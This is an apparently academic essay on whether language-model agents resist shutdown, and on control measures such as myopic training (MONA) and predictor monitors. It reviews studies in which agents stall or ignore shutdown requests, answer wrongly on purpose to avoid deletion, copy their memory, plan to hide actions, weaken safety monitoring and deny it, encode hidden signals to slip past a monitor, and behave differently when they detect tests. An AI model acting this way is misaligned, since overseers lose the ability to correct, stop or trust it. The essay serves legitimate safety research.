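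Cohen and Hutter reply that a part with goals must also have beliefs about the consequences of its actions, though these beliefs need not sit in a dedicated subroutine, as they would in a "model-based" agent. This claim is very close to the knowledge reading, and their reply depends on it. So far, the part's choices have visibly affected only the computation that produces the next prediction, so a model of that computation explains everything the part has experienced. A model in which its choices also affect the outside world would be much more complicated and would fit past experience no better. They therefore expect the part to adopt the simpler model, in which no action leads to control over humanity.

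Cohen and Hutter argue that even a complete description of the Earth, including the computer a system runs on, wouldn't be enough for the system to choose between actions. Choosing requires predictions about actions the system won't take, and the description contains only what the computer actually does. Even if a system had to learn a great deal about the Earth to imitate people, it would still need to add an account of how its other possible choices would affect the world.

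This reply is fairly persuasive for a system that only predicts text, but it is much weaker for an agent with tools. When the database agent runs a command, it then reads what the command did to the server. If reinforcement learning then rewards it for moving the records, its training is full of evidence that its choices affect things outside its own computation, and a model that left out those effects would no longer explain the agent's experience.

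The basic argument is also less reassuring about shutdown than about extinction. No one has ever taken over the world, but many administrators have asked for more time or finished a task before answering a message, and an excellent imitation of them would sometimes do the same. A language model can also imitate fictional characters, including computers that refuse to be switched off.

Cohen and Hutter's argument also relies on the imitated behavior being human, so it would not cover a model trained on transcripts from another model that learned through reinforcement learning. The first model would be trained by imitation, but it would be copying choices that succeeded in getting reward, much as Leela's policy network copied the results of a search.

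### How much does reinforcement learning add?

Byrnes bases his claim that language models still rely mostly on imitation partly on how much information each stage of training provides. In pretraining, the model is corrected at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write 50,000 tokens and then learn only whether the attempt succeeded. Byrnes told Liron Shapira that he expects reinforcement learning to change the network much less than pretraining does, even if a company uses similar amounts of computing power on both.

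Byrnes also relies on experiments that compare models before and after reinforcement learning, such as those in a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues. As he describes the result, when the trained model gets an answer on its first try, the earlier model can usually get it at least once in a thousand tries. Picking one attempt out of a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. He guesses that a network with random settings might have one chance in $10^{100}$ of giving the right answer, so getting from there to the right answer takes about 332 bits. By this measure, pretraining supplies more than 30 times as much information as reinforcement learning. He cautions that researchers outside the leading companies may not know the latest training methods.

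Ten bits can make a large practical difference, though, and the number of bits gained depends on the length of the task. Suppose a job requires 30 correct decisions in a row, and reinforcement learning raises the chance of making each one correctly from 80% to 99%. The chance of finishing the job rises from about 1 in 800 to about 3 in 4, a gain of roughly 9 bits. If the job requires 300 decisions, the same improvement raises the chance of finishing from about 1 in $10^{29}$ to about 1 in 20, a gain of about 92 bits.

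Pretraining also contributes more on longer tasks, so this calculation doesn't overturn Byrnes's ranking. But it shows why experiments on short tasks could understate how much reinforcement learning helps agents that work for hours.

Counting bits is also a doubtful way to predict whether an agent will resist shutdown. A model needs a vast amount of information to know what servers, engineers and migrations are, but the choice between stopping when told to and stalling the engineer then takes only a single bit. Reinforcement learning could therefore contribute very little of what an agent knows and still determine whether it resists shutdown. Byrnes himself thinks reinforcement learning can make models somewhat ruthless, and mentions early examples such as OpenAI's o3, although he says the companies have since learned to limit the damage.

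### What new mathematics says about imitation

By August 2026 it had become hard to maintain that language models struggle with problems no human has solved, as one might expect if they mainly imitate humans. OpenAI had just announced solving ten major problems, including one in Ramsey theory that Gowers, a leading mathematician, hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. In response, Gowers (2026) pointed out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the models could prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples. He didn't yet think they were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, but he expected their abilities to keep changing quickly. By December, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) could mention AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

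One of the autumn's results is especially useful for judging Byrnes's claim, because the developers said how much help the model had. A 3-SAT problem consists of $n$ variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The task is to find out whether some assignment of values meets every condition. Checking all the assignments takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that, whatever algorithm is used, the time needed grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero.

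*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted this hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. For every positive $c$, the algorithm therefore takes less than $2^{cn}$ time on sufficiently large problems. It also counts the assignments that work, which is a harder task. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm using 14 million output tokens and no human input, and the proof has a computer-checked version in the language Lean. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

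The model can't have copied this result from anyone, since many researchers had spent years building on the opposite assumption. Early in 2026, Byrnes told Liron Shapira that language models were much better at imitating what people do over minutes, or perhaps hours, than over days and weeks. The model worked alone for longer than that would suggest. In fourteen million tokens, about as much text as a hundred long novels, it produced a result that human researchers had failed to find in decades.

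The model could still have imitated how mathematicians work. Byrnes had already made this point about olympiad problems. Each problem is new, but tens of thousands of earlier ones are in print with their solutions, and a model that has learned the techniques can try twenty of them until one works. The 3-SAT paper lists 92 references, on subjects as different as tensors and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. A model that knows this work and can try combinations of it for 14 million tokens might reach a new result using only methods it learned from people.

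In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) similarly thinks mathematicians should feel communal pride when a language model produces a new idea. In September, OpenAI's model found a solution that breaks down in finite time for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an added external force. A day earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a related result for the Euler equations and given considerable credit to ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen found this credit to human work validating.

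Byrnes's most demanding test is still unresolved. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years with no new training data, and predicts that they would not build one new field of knowledge on another as humanity has. A single algorithm, even a historic one, doesn't show that they would. But stalling an engineer to avoid shutdown would be much easier than passing this test, so failing the test would be little evidence that an agent couldn't do it.

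The new results also can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Mathematics suits both imitation and reinforcement learning, because it has a huge human literature to imitate and computers can check many of its answers. To separate their effects, one would have to give the model as it was before reinforcement learning the same 14 million tokens and see how far it got.

Wherever the ability came from, the model worked toward a difficult result through a very long series of steps that nobody had laid out for it. This is good evidence that language models can do more than react to the last thing they read. It is much weaker evidence about what the database agent would do when an engineer tries to shut it down, because proving a result about 3-SAT doesn't involve getting past a person who wants the work to stop.

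## What do shutdown experiments reveal about the mechanism?

Researchers have tested language-model agents in many situations where someone is about to shut them down, and some of the agents resist. If the database agent resisted, there could be several explanations. It might foresee that nobody will move the records once it is off, or it might have a trained habit of continuing whatever it has started. It might be imitating an administrator who likes to finish a job, or a fictional computer that won't let anyone unplug it. Or it might have misread its instructions and concluded that the migration takes priority over the engineer's message.

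These explanations overlap. An agent that wrongly thinks the migration comes first may still need foresight to see that a shutdown would interfere with it, and an imitator may need foresight to work out what the person it imitates would do. The important question for the knowledge reading is whether the agent's resistance depends on its predictions. The cleanest test is to change what resistance would achieve and keep everything else the same, but few experiments do this.

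### When the instructions are unclear

The best-known experiment is by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026). As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, the models were told that fetching the next problem would shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

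A habit of carrying on as before doesn't explain the resistance well, because a model that simply fetched the next problem would have triggered its own shutdown. To resist, the model had to depart from its routine after reading a warning that the routine would now lead to shutdown. That looks like foresight, though only a little, since the warning stated the consequence. A habit of getting around whatever interrupts a task could also explain the result, if training had made that habit broad enough to cover shutdown warnings.

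The usual objection is that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. They had a list of problems to solve and a warning that they might not finish it. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task left resistance at 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced resistance to 2%.

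Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, ran further experiments in 2025. According to Thorstad, they told three leading models that the way to shut down was to keep fetching problems, and the models stopped resisting. The models also didn't resist when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This counts against the idea that these models value survival for its own sake, because the threat should have made a model with that value resist harder.

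Thorstad concludes that the original experiment is weak evidence that models would resist a clear shutdown request made for clear reasons. He adds that it is one study of one task, that no model in it could do serious harm by staying on, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance.

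None of this shows that the models lacked foresight. Clearer instructions change what an agent is trying to do, and an agent that foresees the effects of a shutdown will still allow it if it puts the engineer's wishes first. A mistake about priorities doesn't rule out instrumental convergence either. A model that keeps itself running because it thinks it has to finish the math problems is doing much the same as Omohundro's chess robot, with a goal that came from its prompt. The objection works well against claims that models have a drive to survive, but it doesn't show how the models arrived at their behavior.

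An agent may also doubt that a shutdown request comes from someone entitled to make it. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tried to remove this doubt by letting models check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. They cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a shutdown request and recorded what a model did next. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six different requests at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two collections of programming and command-line tasks. They failed to comply in 1.4% of tests on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents.

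In a smaller set of tests without the signature check, most rates were higher. On Terminal-Bench, the rate was 47.5% instead of 11.7% for Qwen 3.8 27B, and 23% instead of zero for Fable 5. Some of this is probably sensible caution, since an agent that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues planted unauthorized shutdown requests in files that the agents read during their work, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

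But doubt about the sender can't explain every case. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Even then, the model could have misunderstood the instruction. In nearly a fifth of the failures in that collection, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing the shutdown. Another model, Kimi K3, received a message that said its token budget was running out and ended with an order to stop. It took the message as a reason to hurry up and apply its fix.

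### Carrying on out of habit

On the two benchmarks, when the model failed to comply, it usually just issued the next command for its task, as if the request hadn't arrived, rather than refusing. On SWE-bench, it gave no reason in about half of the cases. A model could do this without predicting anything about shutdown, if training had taught it to keep working until a task is done. The math experiment is more informative because there the habit of going on to the next step would have led to shutdown.

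Training for long tasks seems to make models persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that this persistence gives models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and says the company paused internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October two of the company's agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it didn't yet have a "satisfying explanation".

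A habit is especially hard to recognize when an agent can resist by doing nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SURVAIVAL*, built 142 scenarios in which a simulated user hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, give up access to a system or let a replacement take over. They counted as self-preservation anything that prevented, delayed or reversed the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. Across 15 models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

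In the twelve scenarios that Zhang and colleagues used for their controlled comparisons, the agent had to carry out the step that threatened its own preservation. Agents showed self-preservation in 30% of these episodes, and in 82% of those cases the step never happened. Typically the agent agreed to the step, then went back to other work or let the conversation end. When the researchers changed the scenarios so that the step would happen unless the agent interfered, agents showed self-preservation slightly more often (35%), but they prevented the step in fewer than half of those cases and usually only objected.

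An agent that promises to shut down and then doesn't may be evading shutdown, or it may have lost track of its promise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent self-preservation comes from limited ability. They also counted an agent as delaying if it handed the decision back to the user, which many users would appreciate. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in 43% of its cases. In about 30% of all the cases they counted, the agent objected or stalled but the user still got the outcome they needed. The overall rate of 26.4% therefore includes everything from mild protest to outright obstruction, and it doesn't measure how many of the agents foresaw anything.

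### Playing a part

A model trained on human text may resist replacement because it predicts that a character in its position would resist. In a relevant experiment, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026) showed 23 models the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one proposed as its replacement, and asked which the company should choose. The replacement always had the higher average score, by up to five percentage points. Each model answered every question twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement.

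Migliarini and colleagues measured how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system but installing the new one when it played the new one. A model that judged only by the scores would never do this. Most of the models did it in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. When playing the old system, they brought up risks and switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when playing the new one.

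Instrumental convergence doesn't obviously predict this pattern. The models had no unfinished work to protect, and the company would usually be better off with the better system. The bias also shrank with more reasoning. It fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot in the small open model gpt-oss-20b, and from 85.6% without written reasoning to 41.6% with it in Qwen3-8B. If a model had worked out that replacement would stop it from achieving some goal of its own, one would expect more reasoning to strengthen the bias, or at least not to remove it.

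These results look more like a model arguing for the side it was given than one planning to survive. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one also lowered the bias of two Qwen3-30B models by 8.7 and 16.5 points, while calling it a competitor raised the bias by about 5 points. But role-playing may not fully explain the bias, since one of these models still had a bias of 32.1% when instructed to accept replacement. Reasoning may have lowered the bias partly by letting models notice that they were being tested, since telling the other model that it was under evaluation lowered its bias by 13.5 points.

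The experiment also measured only recommendations, and a model can show low bias without weighing the evidence. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest bias, 3.5%, but in a separate test with real systems and their published scores, it agreed to let almost any other model replace it, including some with worse scores.

Zhang and colleagues also found signs of role-playing in the written reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B. The model kept referring to its assigned goal, and in 17 of 26 episodes with self-preservation it planned to hide what it was doing. It described nearly every episode as probably a test. An agent's written reasoning may not determine its choice, but if the model did think it was in a test, it had little reason to expect a real deletion.

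### Does resistance depend on what it achieves?

The rats that kept pressing the lever showed that a trained habit can persist after its outcome has lost its value. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) sketches a similar test for AI agents, in which the experimenter can simply tell the agent that an outcome is now worthless. None of the shutdown studies runs exactly this test, but some vary what an agent would gain by resisting shutdown.

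*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested ten models on seven office tasks, such as finishing an analysis before its machine goes out of service or dealing with a budget shortfall. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as interfering with the shutdown controls or taking money from another team's budget. Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

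In the basic condition, where the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that agents could succeed only by breaking the rules, they took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. The agents may have predicted that only the shortcut would work, or they may have kept trying things until something worked, which only requires noticing that the last attempt failed.

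The transcripts fit this simpler explanation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases and confirmed that the agent took a shortcut to complete the task in 83. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first. In 69, it had opened the relevant policy or another document stating the limits before taking the shortcut. When the researchers repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on three tasks, the agents took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did an approved way to report the problem.

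Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also ran two conditions in which the rules permitted the shortcut. Agents took it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and about 0.5% when it didn't, a difference of 7.6 points. This is the best evidence in these studies that agents' choices depend on what those choices will achieve, because neither a difference in permission nor a habit of using every available tool can explain the result.

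A more selective habit could still produce the difference. If agents have learned to move money whenever they see a warning about a shortfall, removing the warning from the task would remove both the habit's trigger and the reason to act. The comparison also can't show whether usefulness would lead an agent to break a rule, because the agent had permission in both conditions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that behavior was sensitive to usefulness, but they found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

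They also found that adding a threat to the agent's existence made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in their scenarios. Their agent blocked the step that the user needed in 24% of episodes when it faced permanent deletion, but in only 12% when it faced restriction instead. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues' agents were making decisions about their own future, whereas taking a shortcut in an office task wouldn't necessarily save the agent.

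The reasons agents gave changed with the facts of the scenario. In episodes with self-preservation, 37% of agents cited their own fate, 30% the task and 19% other people. When the agent faced only restriction, cases that cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, while cases that cited the task stayed at 12%. When the scenario guaranteed that the work would get done without the agent, cases that cited the task fell to about 6%, while cases that cited the agent's fate didn't change. The agents' stated reasons may not be their real ones, but a single habit of resisting probably wouldn't produce this pattern.

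Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios in which the agent faced the same decision with different consequences. In one pair, the agent took a short knowledge test. When doing well meant that someone would replace the agent and delete its weights (the numbers that make up its trained network), it gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of episodes, compared with 5% when the score had no effect. Habit doesn't easily explain this difference, since training normally rewards correct answers. The agent had to connect a good score with deletion and then act against its usual behavior.

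In another pair, a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The agent preserved itself in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. Telling the user about the notes would have been enough to protect them, so the researchers counted keeping or copying the memory as self-preservation. In these cases, the agent's survival may have been a side effect of protecting the clinic. Protecting the clinic would still be a response to consequences, and it shows how an agent could resist shutdown for reasons most people would find sympathetic.

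The agents did not seem to favor themselves in every situation. When an operations agent had to list the services that should survive a cost cut, it bent the rules to save an ordinary tool in 64% of episodes and to save itself in 51%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it doesn't suggest that agents protect themselves more than other tools. A general reluctance to remove anything that still works would explain both figures.

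The scenarios in these comparisons differ in wording as well as in consequences, so the mention of a free clinic might make a model cautious even if it predicted nothing about the notes. But alarming language alone doesn't seem to explain the results, because agents blocked the necessary step slightly less often when the researchers exaggerated the consequences into a disaster.

One of Biyani and colleagues' six shutdown messages comes close to a devaluation test, although they don't present it as one. It says only that the requesting team has canceled the task and that nobody will merge the agent's changes, without telling the agent to stop. When the signature check was available, models still stopped after this message more often than after any of the others in all three collections. In the developer conversations, they kept going after 0.3% of these messages, compared with 2.7% of direct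 orders to stop.

We would expect this of an agent that works for the sake of the result. But authority may matter as much as usefulness. In the same conversations, a message that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt did almost as well, at 0.4%. It did best on both benchmarks when there was no signature check. The messages differ in too many ways to show which feature changed the models' behavior.

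### An experiment that would separate the readings

A better test would change what resistance achieves while keeping the shutdown message, the rules and, as far as possible, the words the same. Suppose the database agent's manual describes two kinds of shutdown with invented names. Another machine finishes the job after an amber stop, but not after a slate stop. In half of the runs, the manual swaps the two descriptions. The engineer always announces that an amber stop will happen in ten minutes, and the rules always forbid agents to delay an amber stop.

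A habit triggered by the engineer's message would make the agent stall equally often in both versions, and so would a mistake about priorities, because the instructions are identical. But if the agent stalls in 8% of runs when stopping would leave the job unfinished and in 2% when another machine would finish it, then what it has read about the consequences is affecting its choice. The agent can't have learned from its training texts which kind of stop abandons a job, because the names are new.

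Imitation is harder to rule out. An administrator who follows the rules would stop in both versions, while a less scrupulous one might stall only when it mattered. To imitate the less scrupulous administrator in a situation nobody has written about, the agent would have to work out when stalling mattered. An agent that did this would satisfy the knowledge reading, even if it had no goal beyond imitation.

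*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. The two prompts in each pair set the same task and differ only in what will happen if the model succeeds. Judges compare the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes.

The shutdown experiment would need many runs, because resistance is rare in most models. Researchers would need about 200 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between resistance rates of 2% and 8%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave each model 21 runs per condition, far too few to compare conditions within a single model. The runs should also cover many unfamiliar situations, with the consequences sometimes described in a schedule or a colleague's message instead of a manual, because otherwise the experiment might show only that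 the agent is good at reading manuals.

The researchers should also ask separate copies of the agent what will happen to the records after an amber stop. If the copies answer correctly but the agent stalls equally often in both versions, it has the relevant knowledge but isn't using it. The knowledge reading wouldn't cover its resistance, though the optimization reading still might if stalling reliably got the records moved.

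A clear difference between the versions would support the knowledge reading but wouldn't show that the agent searches. The agent might have searched by comparing the results of stalling and stopping, or it might have learned to respond directly to a predicted loss. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* similarly argues that an agent can solve a task as simple as devaluation in many ways, so its behavior alone does little to narrow down the explanation. To test for search, researchers would have to change the agent's prediction for one option at a time, inside the network or in its written reasoning, and see whether its choice changes to match.

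## How does each reading change the risk assessment of current agents?

A company that wants to deploy the database agent next month can't wait for researchers to edit the agent's predictions one at a time. Someone has to decide from the evidence available now whether the agent is safe enough, and which evidence matters depends on which of the three readings they use.

| Reading | What an assessor must establish | Where to expect power-seeking | How far a clean test carries over | Safeguards that address the cause |
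|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The agent compares the predicted results of several plans, and its model covers shutdown | Wherever its search can reach a plan in which power serves its goal | To situations where it has no more time, actions or information than in the test | Limit the depth of search or the permitted actions; check plans before the agent acts |
| Knowledge | The agent predicts what shutdown would do, and changing that prediction changes its choice | Wherever it predicts that resisting would serve its goal, even the first time | To situations where, by its own predictions, resisting would achieve no more than in the test | Withhold knowledge of shutdown and oversight; use predictors that don't act |
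| Optimization | Which outcomes the agent reliably brings about, in which situations, and what its training rewarded | In situations like those where resisting paid off in training, and elsewhere only if the behavior generalizes | To situations that resemble the tested ones | Change what training rewards, or how the agent learns from interruptions |

On every reading, the assessor also has to find out what the agent is trying to do.

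### Two agents with the same test result

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two agents each face 1,000 situations in which resisting shutdown would help them finish a job. In 900 of these, which resemble their training, each agent resists 1% of the time, or 9 times. The other 100 are unfamiliar. One agent acts from habit, and because little in these unfamiliar situations triggers the habit, it resists in 2% of them, bringing its total to 11. The other agent predicts how each shutdown would affect its work and resists in 40% of them, bringing its total to 49.

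An assessor who tested only familiar situations would have found a rate of 1% for both agents and expected about 10 cases from each. The true number is close to 10 for the first agent but about 50 for the second.

A few unfamiliar tests would help a great deal in telling the two agents apart. Over ten such tests, the agent with foresight has a 99.4% chance of resisting at least once, compared with 18% for the agent with the habit. If the assessor waits for two cases of resistance before raising the alarm, the chance of an alarm is about 95% for the agent with foresight and 2% for the agent with the habit.

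This works only if the agents behave in tests as they would in use. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a November 2026 lecture by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models on human ratings. Christiano said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behavior. If the agent with foresight recognized half of the unfamiliar tests and always complied in those, the chance of catching it at least once in ten tests would fall to 89%. If it recognized all of them, the assessor would never catch it. An agent without foresight can also behave differently in tests, as Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy did, but only if its training rewarded the difference.

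Some situations are also too dangerous to set up as tests. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers have to infer how an AI would behave in these situations from how it behaves when it couldn't succeed. The chance of success could change the decision of a system with foresight, but it makes no difference to a system acting from habit unless it changes what the situation looks like.

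But the 40% is an assumption, and foresight doesn't imply it. Suppose the second agent has learned to stop whenever an authorized person wants it to. Its understanding of people might help it recognize unusual requests to stop, so that it resists on only 0.5% of the unfamiliar occasions. Its total would then average 9.5, which is lower than the total for the agent with the habit. Foresight makes familiar tests a less reliable guide, but the error can go in either direction.

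### Limiting search

If the danger comes from search, developers can restrict it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest limiting an AI to planning over a short horizon so that it can't devise complex and dangerous plans. In the earlier example, shortening the agent's search by one command was enough to keep it from taking over the spare server.

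The main objection is that developers may not control where the search happens. They can lower the depth setting of a chess program's tree search, but the Sokoban network had no such setting. A language-model agent can compare plans in its written reasoning or perhaps inside its network.

A limit on the length of an agent's reasoning could still be useful even if it doesn't stop all planning. If the agent can work out its most elaborate plans only by writing them down, the limit rules out some of those plans, and overseers can read the rest.

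But an agent's text can carry information that its overseers miss. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a Gemini model to judge loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model described the same finances more negatively for some nationalities and used that tone to make its decision. A monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never flagged the rewritten text.

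A monitor's penalties may not be the only reason a model hides what it is doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded references to nationality. The model still left them out and encoded the information in the tone. The researchers suspect it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. So developers can't be sure of getting honest reasoning just by not penalizing what it reveals.

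### Withholding knowledge

Bengio and colleagues also suggest keeping an AI's knowledge narrow. A developer might remove texts about AI oversight from the training data, or avoid telling the agent which machine it runs on.

The problem with the database agent is that its work requires most of the relevant facts. It stops and restarts processes, so it has to know that a stopped process writes no records. If it also knows that it is a process, it can work out that a shutdown will end its work. A developer could reply that the agent doesn't need to know everything, so it could foresee this without knowing where the shutdown controls are or which password they need.

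Ignorance can also make an agent less safe. Thorstad describes an agent that learned in training to open chests with keys. When it was later put in places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations, and notes that any current language model can explain why hoarding the keys would be a mistake. If he is right, an agent that knows little about why people shut systems down may be more likely to learn the wrong lesson from being told to stop.

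Limiting what the agent can do avoids this problem, and it helps on all three readings. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who can't act on the world however intelligent they are. But an agent that migrates databases needs broad permissions.

### Shortening the horizon of rewards

Training an agent on the final result credits every step that led to it, including steps its developers would object to. Suppose stalling the engineer earns nothing at the time but lets the agent finish the migration five steps later, for a reward of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the stalling with $10 \times 0.9^5$, or about 5.9.

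Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a training method that removes this credit. They call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. At each step, the agent learns to maximize only

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. If the overseer gives stalling a score of −1, the agent learns not to stall, even if stalling would have saved the whole migration.

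The MONA paper proves that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive, at any given step, to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it could raise the agent's score. A MONA agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action.

One of the MONA experiments is close to a test of shutdown resistance. An agent in a small grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so the agent can score more by first pushing a box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes in the hole. Agents that optimized over a long horizon blocked the camera. The MONA agent, which optimized over a shorter horizon, pushed in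 one box and let the episode end. The researchers computed these policies with value iteration, a planning method that works from the rules of the task, so a shorter horizon can restrain model-based agents as well as model-free ones.

The benefit is lost when approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval score. The model being trained learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary.

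MONA also limits what an agent can learn. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such moves difficult or impossible to learn. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, concludes that shortsighted training, imitation of humans and pessimism all appear to unavoidably make a system less capable, and that countries will therefore need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

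The most serious objection for a language-model agent is that its goals may not come from this stage of training. MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise give for multi-step schemes, but not the agent's knowledge or its ability to plan. An agent whose existing character leads it to protect its work may still stall. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and also that MONA can't prevent misbehavior that is rewarded within a single step. They offer it as one safeguard among several. Not rewarding a bad tendency still has some value, even if the tendency came from elsewhere.

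The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. It describes them as too weak and too rarely used for important work to justify the method's drawbacks. That judgment is harder to defend for agents that manage companies' servers without supervision.

### Predictors that do not act

Bengio and colleagues mainly propose building systems that understand the world but don't pursue goals in it. Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model that produces theories to explain data, and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Someone could ask how likely the migration is to finish if the agent stalls the engineer. The system might answer 80%, but it wouldn't act to stall the engineer.

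The proposal assumes that knowledge alone isn't dangerous. This is compatible with the knowledge reading, which requires that predictive knowledge guide an agent's choices. The proposal would make no sense if having a world model were enough to make a system seek power.

A predictor could also supervise an agent. Before the database agent runs a command, the predictor would estimate the chance that the command interferes with a shutdown, and a simple program would block it if the estimate were above, say, 1%. This safeguard would work the same way whether the agent chose the command by search, foresight or habit.

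A prediction can affect events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote, so a system could in principle exert influence by choosing its forecasts. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect. They also want a training objective whose only best solution is the correct probabilities, so that more computing power brings the system closer to honest answers.

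A user could easily turn such a predictor into an agent by asking it which command is most likely to get the records moved, running that command, reporting the result and asking again. Together, the user and predictor would choose each action by its predicted result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on technical guardrails, security and law to prevent it.

People would also have a reason to turn a predictor into an agent, because a system that does the work is usually worth more than one that only answers questions about it. Gwern argued this in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The best reply is that a predictor doesn't have to replace agents to be useful. A company that wants an agent can still use a predictor to check it, though the checks will slow the agent down and sometimes block harmless commands.

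### Who is worried, and why

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano said in his Toronto lectures that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems "pursuing goals" would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. He puts the risk at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

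He traces the problem to what training rewards, as the optimization reading does, and his reasons have little to do with whether anyone builds a planner into these systems. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his and Hinton's argument that training on human ratings teaches a model to get high scores rather than to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

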